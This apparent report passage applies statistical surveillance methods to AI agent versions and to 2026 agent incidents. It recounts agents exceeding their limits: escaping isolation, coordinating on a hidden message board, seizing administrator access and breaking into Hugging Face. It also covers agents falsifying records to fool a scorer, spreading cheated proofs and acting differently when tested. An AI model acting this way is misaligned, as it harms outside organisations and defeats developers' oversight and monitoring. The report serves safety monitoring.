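The company could also update less often. If it kept one version for ten months, it would expect five losses, and its chance of detecting a doubled risk would rise to 51%. But its users would wait up to ten months for improvements, some of which might make the agent safer.

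### Pooling versions or testing them separately

The alternative to restarting is to pool the versions, adding up their losses as if they were one product. Each method can miss a fault that the other would detect. In the invented example below, the company has released eight versions, each with one expected loss. In one case the eighth version is a bad update, and in the other every version has the same moderate fault. LLR is the log likelihood ratio that MaxSPRT compares with its critical value.

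| | Bad update | Persistent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in versions 1 to 7 | 1 each | 2 each |
| Losses in version 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Pooled test (critical value 3.06) | 12 against 8, LLR 0.87, no signal | 16 against 8, LLR 3.09, signal |
| Separate tests (critical value 1.77) | 5 against 1, LLR 4.05, signal for version 8 | 2 against 1 each time, never a signal |

Pooling incidents across versions hides the bad update because the seven ordinary versions dilute it. The persistent fault goes undetected when each version is tested separately, because two losses in each version are never enough for a signal, however many versions have them. A safety team that looks only at the latest version could go years without detecting that an agent destroys twice as many files as it should.

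If no version adds risk, the total should match the expected count however many updates there have been. The false alarm rate of a pooled test therefore doesn't depend on the versions being equally risky, and an update alone is no reason to restart the test. The assumption of similar risk does matter for the test's power and for the risk estimate. In the first case, none of the eight versions has the pooled relative risk of 1.5.

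#### Letting versions share information

A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two. It assumes that the versions' relative risks scatter around a shared average, estimates that average from all of them, and pulls each version's own estimate towards it. This is the same kind of shrinkage that analysts use for small counts in screening. One simple form is

estimate = (k + losses) ÷ (k ÷ m + expected losses)

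where m is the average relative risk and k expresses how alike the versions are. A k of 4 means that their relative risks typically differ from the average by about half of it. In the bad-update case, the first seven versions give an average of 1, so the estimate for version 8 is (4 + 5) ÷ (4 + 1) = 1.8. In the other case the average is 2, and the estimate for version 8 is also 2, now with support from 16 losses instead of two.

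The model also gives probabilities that the company can use in its decision rule. The probability that version 8 more than doubled the risk was 4% before its losses arrived and is now 33%. The company's protocol requires a pause at 20%, so if the company treats a more than doubled risk as the hazard, it has to pause even though the estimated increase is less than a doubling.

Choosing k is difficult. The estimate for version 8 would be 3.0 if k were 1 and 1.2 if k were 20, and eight versions with about one loss each provide almost no evidence about which value is right. The company could estimate k from how much a more common harm, such as unwanted deletions that users can undo, has varied between versions, but permanent losses might vary more. A hierarchical model also does not limit false alarms by itself, so the company would need to simulate many harmless series of versions and count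 how often its rule raised an alarm.

#### Discounting older evidence

The company could instead keep earlier evidence but give it less weight. If it halves the weight of all earlier evidence at every update, version 7 counts half as much as version 8, and version 6 a quarter as much. The bad update then stands out, with about six weighted losses against two expected. The persistent fault produces only about four against two, and it will never produce more, because the weights add up to less than two versions' worth of evidence. With a weight of 80%, the total could approach five versions' worth, but a bad update would take longer to detect. The published critical values do not apply to weighted counts, so this method needs its own simulations too.

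It seems sensible to discount earlier evidence more after a new model than after a reworded prompt, although Anthropic found that a two-sentence instruction limiting length in Claude Code had an outsized effect. The company should at least set the discount for each kind of change in advance, because a manager who chose it after seeing the losses could make it large enough to cancel almost any result.

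#### Testing for a change at each update

The last option, which needs no outside baseline, is to test whether the new version differs from the old ones. In the bad-update case, version 8 has an eighth of the sessions but five of the 12 losses. If all eight versions were equally risky, the chance of it having five or more would be 1.1%. Comparing it with version 7 alone gives 11%, so data from older versions are useful even to a team that cares only about the newest. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes near real-time monitoring as particularly effective at similar moments, when a vaccine is new, its brand changes or officials recommend it to more people.

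A test for change can't find a fault that persists across versions, because nothing changes. The company would therefore do best to run both a pooled test and a separate test of each new version. It might allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each year for the pooled test and divide another 2.5% among the expected updates. Each test would have less power than it would alone, but together they could catch both persistent faults and those introduced by an update.

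### Influenza vaccines: a new version every year

Some medical products change regularly. Manufacturers update seasonal influenza vaccines each year to match the strains the World Health Organization recommends, and regulators have had to decide how much of the evidence about last year's vaccine applies to this year's.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) used to require a small trial of every new formulation of influenza vaccine, with at least 50 people in each of two age groups. *Challenges in implementing yearly enhanced safety surveillance of influenza vaccination in Europe* explains why it dropped this requirement in 2015. A large body of safety data already existed, the yearly change of strains was unlikely to affect safety much, and the trials were too small to be informative. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a harm in a group of 50 people can't rule out a rate as high as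 6%.

The agency replaced the trials with yearly surveillance at the start of each season. *Report from enhanced safety surveillance of two influenza vaccines* says the surveillance was meant to detect any significant change in the frequency or severity of expected reactions, compared with the previous year's vaccine. Manufacturers also had to analyse more than one batch, to distinguish a fault in the formulation from a fault in one production run. An AI company that releases a new model and a new prompt on the same day has a similar problem separating the effects of the two.

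Europe has since dropped that requirement as well. EMA's *Explanatory note on the withdrawal of the Interim guidance* (2025) took effect in June 2025, because EMA considers that its ordinary monitoring system now serves the same purpose. Australia's regulator, the TGA, still expects manufacturers to be able to detect an increase in expected reactions quickly, especially after a change of strain, but it lets them argue that a clean record for the same product in the Northern Hemisphere makes extra surveillance unnecessary.

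Gandhi and colleagues report that, during the 2017–18 flu season, US researchers made weekly comparisons between the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among older people who had received the flu vaccine and the rate in the five previous seasons. Pooling data on the earlier vaccines gave them a stable baseline for testing the new one. An AI company could do the same with its last five model versions, but any fault those versions shared would become part of the baseline.

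The assumption that a new strain makes little difference has occasionally been wrong. In April 2010, Australia suspended seasonal influenza vaccination for children under five after a cluster of febrile convulsions, which investigators linked to one manufacturer's vaccine. The problem seems to have arisen because the manufacturer used its usual production method on that year's new strains, so records from earlier seasons could not have revealed it.

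AI developers have much less reason than influenza vaccine makers to assume that successive versions are alike. Influenza vaccines change on a known schedule, most of the production process stays the same, and decades of experience show that the risk usually changes little. A developer typically replaces a model to change its behaviour. The new agent may also take on tasks that the old one could not do, and nobody has data on harm from those tasks.

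### Medical software with approved change plans

Medical software is a closer comparison, because its makers can update it as quickly as an AI company updates an agent. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

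Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that each new version still finds at least 90% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. Analysts can then compare versions by their scores on this test and by the injuries and malfunctions that hospitals and manufacturers report after release. For stand-alone medical software, the identifier that regulators use to track devices includes the version number, so analysts can match a report to the right release.

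An acceptance test of a few hundred scans can show that a new version still does its main job, but it can't reveal a harm that affects one patient in 100,000. An AI company may be able to test for rarer harms, because a test session costs much less than a properly labelled scan. If the file-tidying agent completed 300,000 varied test sessions without a permanent loss, the company could be 95% confident that the rate of such losses was below one per 100,000 sessions, to the extent that the artificial folders resembled real ones.

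The plans are also easier to write for a product with one narrow purpose. The maker of a general agent can't list in advance everything a new model might do differently, but it could still sort its changes into those that need only the standard test, such as a reworded prompt, and those that need a fresh review, such as permission to spend money. The Claude Code episode suggests that even the first group should go through the full test.

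### Staged release and random assignment

One advantage AI companies have over drug companies is that a popular agent can accumulate in days the use that took eight months in the earlier example. At 5 million sessions a month, the company would expect 50 permanent losses a month if the agent added no risk. If the agent doubled that risk and the same MaxSPRT plan detected it, the signal would come after about 2.4 days on average. Frequent updates are therefore a much smaller statistical problem for the largest products than for specialised ones, although even a popular agent may be replaced before its rarest harms appear.

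A developer that hosts its own model can also correct or withdraw it for everyone. Anthropic removed the length limit four days after introducing it. A US export-control directive later led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch, according to This week in Claude's *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The suspension was unrelated to incident counts, but a developer could withdraw a model in the same way in response to a signal.

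A company can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make the product less capable. The table shows an invented plan with five-day stages for an agent that handles 200,000 sessions a day.

| Share of users on the new version | Sessions on the new version | Unwanted deletions expected | Permanent losses expected |
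|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 100 | 5 |

If the update tripled the rate of unwanted deletions, a threshold of five would detect the change 71% of the time in the first stage, and the second stage would almost certainly detect it if the first did not. An increase in permanent losses takes longer to detect. By the end of the third stage, a threshold of 11 losses would detect a doubled rate about two-thirds of the time. The update would have caused about six additional losses by then, compared with 30 if every user had received it on the first day. If the update is an improvement, however, the plan leaves most users with the more dangerous version for another two weeks. A company repairing a known fault should therefore move through the stages faster.

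The company should choose the early users at random. Gandhi and colleagues note that the first people to receive a vaccine tend to be at higher risk of the outcomes researchers are monitoring, which can produce false signals. People who volunteer for a new version of an agent are probably heavy users with more files to lose. The company should also keep each user on one version, since a folder that one version has disorganised may cause the other to make a mistake. Everyone in an office with a shared drive should have the same version.

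With random assignment, the company also does not need an expected count from past data. But the comparison group's count is also subject to chance, so the company needs more incidents to reach a conclusion. If 20 losses occur where past data give an expected count of exactly 10, the probability of a count that high by chance is 0.3%. If 20 occur in the new group and 10 in an equally large old group, the corresponding probability is 4.9%. Kulldorff and Silva note that with two equal groups, even four events are too few for a signal, because all four would fall in the exposed group by chance one time in 16.

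Companies can make some comparisons before any user is at risk. Solozobov says it is standard practice among large payment processors to run a candidate model in "shadow", in parallel with the current one, before it takes over. A new version of the file-tidying agent could list the files it would delete in real sessions while the old version did the actual work. Staff would then check the list for files that users wanted to keep. This works well for the first few actions, but later steps are not comparable if the two versions would have left the folder in different states.

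None of these comparisons will detect a fault that the old and new versions share. To find one, the company could keep a small random group of users on a much older version or on a tool that doesn't use AI. If another company supplies the model, the older version will eventually be retired and become unavailable. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights, and its release notes invite researchers to request continued access to several of its retired models.

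### Open weights cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these advantages because it can't delete the copies people have downloaded. A drug recall also misses some packets in people's homes, but those eventually run out or expire, while people can keep using and copying a downloaded model indefinitely.

The developer also can no longer measure exposure, because it doesn't know how many sessions the model runs, which tools people have connected to it or which safeguards they have removed. Users may retrain the model, creating versions the developer doesn't know about. If someone reports an incident, investigators may not be able to tell which version caused it.

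Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could offer the model as a hosted service, monitor it in stages, and release the weights only after a set amount of use without a serious signal. But a clean record for the hosted model would be weak evidence about a copy without safeguards, so the developer would also need to test the model without them. After release, companies that build products on the open weights could still monitor their own versions, and a regulator could combine their incident counts.

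### Version data that reports need

An incident report that names only the product is of little use for any of these comparisons. It should make it possible to recover at least the following:

- **The model that actually responded.** This may not be the one the user chose, as Anthropic said of Fable 5 at its launch.
- **The system prompt.** Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and that some chats use other versions. Outsiders therefore can't reconstruct the prompt from the date. Even this is more than most companies offer. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, describes Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products.
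- **The application build and settings.** Without these, nobody could have separated the users affected by the change in Claude Code's default reasoning from those affected by the bug.
- **The tools and permissions.** These include the version of each tool and whether a person had to approve the agent's actions.
- **The safeguards.** A stricter classifier can reduce harm while the model stays the same, and a failed one can increase it.
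- **The release group.** Analysts need to know whether the company assigned the user to this version at random, and on what date.

Users can't be expected to know any of this, so the software could attach a single configuration number to each session and complaint. The company could keep a dated record of what each number means, and would also have to count sessions by configuration number. The record would be a good candidate for GovAI's proposed data preservation rules.

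Analysts don't need to test every combination of the recorded details. If five parts of an agent each changed once a month on different days, the agent would have about 60 configurations in a year. With six losses expected a year, each configuration would have an average of 0.1 expected losses. Analysts should group the same sessions in several ways, first by model, then by prompt, then by tool. Grouping by prompt could have linked the mid-April decline in three Claude models to one instruction, a link that separate analyses of each model might have missed. Each additional grouping adds another chance of a false alarm, so before the update goes out, the company should list the groupings it will test.

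## Applying the methods to the AI agent incidents of 2026

The file-tidying agent is invented, but in 2026 several real AI agents acted on websites and computer systems whose owners were not involved in testing them. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, so they are a good test of whether the methods could have detected a growing hazard before it did serious damage.

### When each incident happened and who heard about it

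| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model entered an outside computer system during a security test | January | August, by Anthropic | To the affected party, and to the public on 9 September |
| Agents used urlquery.net, a web security service, to get around restrictions | From 6 March or earlier | By September, by outside researchers | To the public on 23 September |
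| Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October, by Anthropic | To the White House, the agencies involved and the public by 9 October |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 10–13 July | By 13 July by Hugging Face, 19–20 July by OpenAI | To the public by Hugging Face on 16 July; to Hugging Face and the public by OpenAI by 21 July |
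| Agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organisations | 25–28 July | By early August, by the institute | To GitHub, then to the public on 4 August |
| Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff | October | October or later | To the public, by Epoch AI |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes the January case. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) and on 30 July disclosed three intrusions. That search missed some transcripts, and staff found the January intrusion in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

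The intrusion rate in these searches depends heavily on how exposure is measured. Three intrusions in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, but four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The smaller set is closer to the right exposure because it contains security tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. In the larger set, a first scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts.

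Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) refers to the visa application form only as "a sensitive form on a real website" and names none of the organisations involved. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a newspaper report that identified the State Department. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the months and reports that officials had not processed any of the applications when the company discovered them. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the agents filed the applications after practice websites failed to load.

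Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes three events in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. They occurred during an outside alignment test involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data.

Disclosure took about a week for the UK institute's tests and more than seven months for the January intrusion. An analyst who sorted the incidents by disclosure date would see almost nothing before July and a cluster from July to October. Some of that cluster is stimulated reporting, since companies searched their records much harder after the Hugging Face break-in became public. The cluster alone does not show that agents became more dangerous in July.

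### What a monitor could have known before the break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and without internet access, but they used a shared software store to exchange messages, and on 26 May one reached the internet.

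| Date | What had happened | What OpenAI's staff knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May | OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages and reached the internet; Anthropic's had entered an outside system and filed a visa application | One team had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access | None of these events |
| 7 July | OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator access to the software store and caused an outage | Security staff had investigated the outage, but their leaders did not know about the board | None of these events |
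| 16 July | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | No alert had reached the security team | An AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose agent it was |
| 21 July | Agents had also taken control of an OpenAI research cluster | Their agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were responsible |

When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, outsiders still did not know that the agents had organised themselves. The company first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 September, the president of METR testified to a Senate subcommittee about agent incidents (Painter, 2026). By then Anthropic's agents had filed all 20 visa applications, but the public did not know about any of them.

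The public had other warnings. By late May METR had documented 44 cases in which agents overreached, deceived their operators or both, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Some evidence of the 2026 incidents was also on the open internet before anyone recognised it. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used the site's records to find three attempted hacks of public data providers in May and June, and linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents.

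The May sighting stands out because we know what followed. To judge fairly whether it should have stopped the tests, we would also need to know how many similar sightings led to nothing. There may have been several. A letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026) quotes a staff member as saying that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one such sighting in 200 leads to a break-in. That 0.5% probability would justify an inquiry but probably not a halt to all testing. Suppose also that an outage and stolen administrator access are 20 times as likely before a break-in as at other times. Anyone who knew about both the May sighting and the July outage would then put the probability of a break-in at 9%. That could well justify a delay of a few days, which would do little harm compared with an attack on another company.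 Nobody could make this calculation, because the people who handled the outage had not heard about the message board. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that helped investigate, reports that OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitors, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. A fairer test would include incidents that nobody had used to adjust the monitors, as well as ordinary runs.

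Outsiders have not checked what OpenAI knew in May. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

### Why California did not require a report

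At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The break-in did not cause the physical harm or mass damage that three of the law's four triggers require. The remaining trigger concerns a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena examine its conditions. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills. It was less clear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all. The hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents did limited damage to one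 company, far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the law addresses.

Further evidence of deception came on 26 August, after the hearing, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents seemed to be trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people, so lawyers could still disagree about whether the agents had deceived their developer. If the law had applied, OpenAI's 15-day deadline would have expired around 4 August, three weeks before the report.

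### One event or 700?

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. An analyst could count this as one event or 700. The other incidents raise the same counting problem.

| Incident | Counting each agent, action or form | Counting shared causes | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 700 | 1 | A message board that all the agents could read |
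| Visa applications | 20 | 1 | Practice websites that did not load |
| UK institute's tests | 19 | 1 | One testing programme with internet access |
| Claude's intrusions in security tests | 4 | 1 | One partner's misconfigured tests |
| Total | 743 | 4 | |

Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI expected 0.5 break-ins in a year of testing and monitored them with MaxSPRT, using the earlier critical value of 3.06. The log likelihood ratio is about 4,370 if the company counts 700 events, but 0.19 if it counts one. The test cannot signal until there have been at least three events. Even if the true rate of separate break-ins had tripled, the chance of three or more in a year would be only 19%.

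Neither result is very useful. The first comes from treating 700 agents as if each had independently decided to attack, when most were following one another. The second is statistically sound, but the test would not raise an alarm until two more break-ins had occurred.

Counting agents can also make a repair look more effective than it is. Suppose OpenAI changes its safeguards and then runs the same amount of testing without another break-in. If the 700 agents were all part of one event, the fall from 700 to zero is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a single event would fall in the earlier period half the time even if the repair did nothing.

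#### How many independent agents were there?

Statisticians have a standard correction for groups whose members tend to behave alike:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two agents in the same group, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always do the same thing. If the 1,200 agents had been independent, the 58% who attacked would have a 95% interval of 56% to 61%. If ρ were 0.1, a value invented for illustration, they would provide as much information as about ten independent agents, and the interval would widen to roughly 28% to 89%. An analyst can't estimate ρ from a single message board and would need data from several groups of agents, including some that never attacked anyone.

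The true correlation was probably high. Redwood Research reports that the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read Hugging Face's files. The agents also had similar reasons to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of those discussed on the board were among the 198 that its models had never solved. The count of 700 might have been higher if a large share of the agents had not stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, apparently because something outside their control shut them down.

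OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the attackers were at most about 3.5% of the total. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% therefore describes a partly self-selected group, and a randomly chosen agent might have been much less willing to join.

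The UK institute's tests give three rates of unsanctioned behavior. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, or 16 per 100. Noqta reports that all 19 happened in ten of the attempts, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten to its Mythos 5 model, which made 43 attempts, a rate of 21%. The last rate is the most useful for judging Mythos 5, because the others include attempts by an OpenAI model. These rates may not apply to ordinary use, since models may behave differently when they detect a test. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected one.

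### Cheating that spreads between agents

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared the same fault and also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. It went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

How far cheating spreads among agents can depend heavily on how many of them see each cheat. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose an agent that sees another agent cheat has a 40% chance of copying it. If two more agents see each new cheat, it leads to an average of 0.8 further cheats, and the chain dies out after about five agents on average. If three see it, the average rises to 1.2, and the cheating can spread until no agents are left to copy it. A small change in who can see whose work could therefore turn a handful of cheats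 into hundreds.

Google DeepMind saw cheating spread this way among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one found a flaw in the automatic checker, and they then used it to get fake proofs of the other 34 accepted in 27 minutes. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fake ones and learned from them, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

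About 24% of DeepMind's agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked suspicious proofs, warned other agents and filed complaints, but they could not stop the cheats. Complaints like these are a kind of spontaneous report, and a company could send them to someone who can stop the run. But it could not rely on agents to make them. In the Hugging Face case, some agents refused to take part, but the Cooperative AI Foundation knows of no evidence that any tried to report the others.

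For these reasons, the cluster is a better unit than the agent for a test that assumes independence. A company could write a rule in advance that puts agents in the same cluster if they could see one another's work or if the same fault affected them. It would count clusters to test whether incidents had become more frequent, and record the size of each cluster separately. The sizes would help it decide how strongly to respond, because missing a fault does more harm when the fault can affect 700 agents.

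Even separate clusters may share a cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a security test in which engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain, and a few models tried to get into the real site. If Irregular had used that test with several developers, each might have reported what looked like an unrelated incident. The intrusions at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute also all happened during security tests with reduced safeguards. Four clusters therefore probably count as fewer than four independent events.

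### Which tools would have helped

Expert review of individual cases would have helped most. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating and using the internet in settings that were supposed to prevent both. These observations were enough to show that the controls had failed, without comparison to an expected count. A reviewer could have asked how many agents were involved, what they were saying and whether they could do it again. The review would also have preserved evidence that was lost in July, when rebuilding the software store erased the first message board before the leaders of the response understood what it was.

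The review would have had to be fast. In July, 53 agents posted on the main board within three hours of its first message, and the break-in followed less than three days later. OpenAI has since connected its monitors to automatic alerts. When an alert is in the most severe category, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default, because a needless pause does much less harm in an internal test than in a product with millions of users.

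A register of near misses would have helped next, starting with one inside OpenAI. That register could have shown the May sighting to the security staff who investigated the outage in July. A register shared between companies could also have prompted Anthropic and others to check their own tests for unexpected internet access in June instead of late July. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* already lists cases that outsiders have found, but volunteers cannot see what happens on a company's own computers.

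No register can include an incident that nobody has noticed, so Anthropic could not have shared its January intrusion before August. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office was repeating the question because Anthropic's first reply had not answered it.

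A formal statistical test would have added little on the break-ins, which were too few, too closely connected and too different from anything in a reliable baseline. It could have been more useful for the minor misconduct that came before them. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. These events may have been frequent enough for a CUSUM chart to detect the rise while training was still under way. But OpenAI measured them only afterwards, so it would need to apply the chart to earlier training runs to find out how often the chart would have raised a false alarm.
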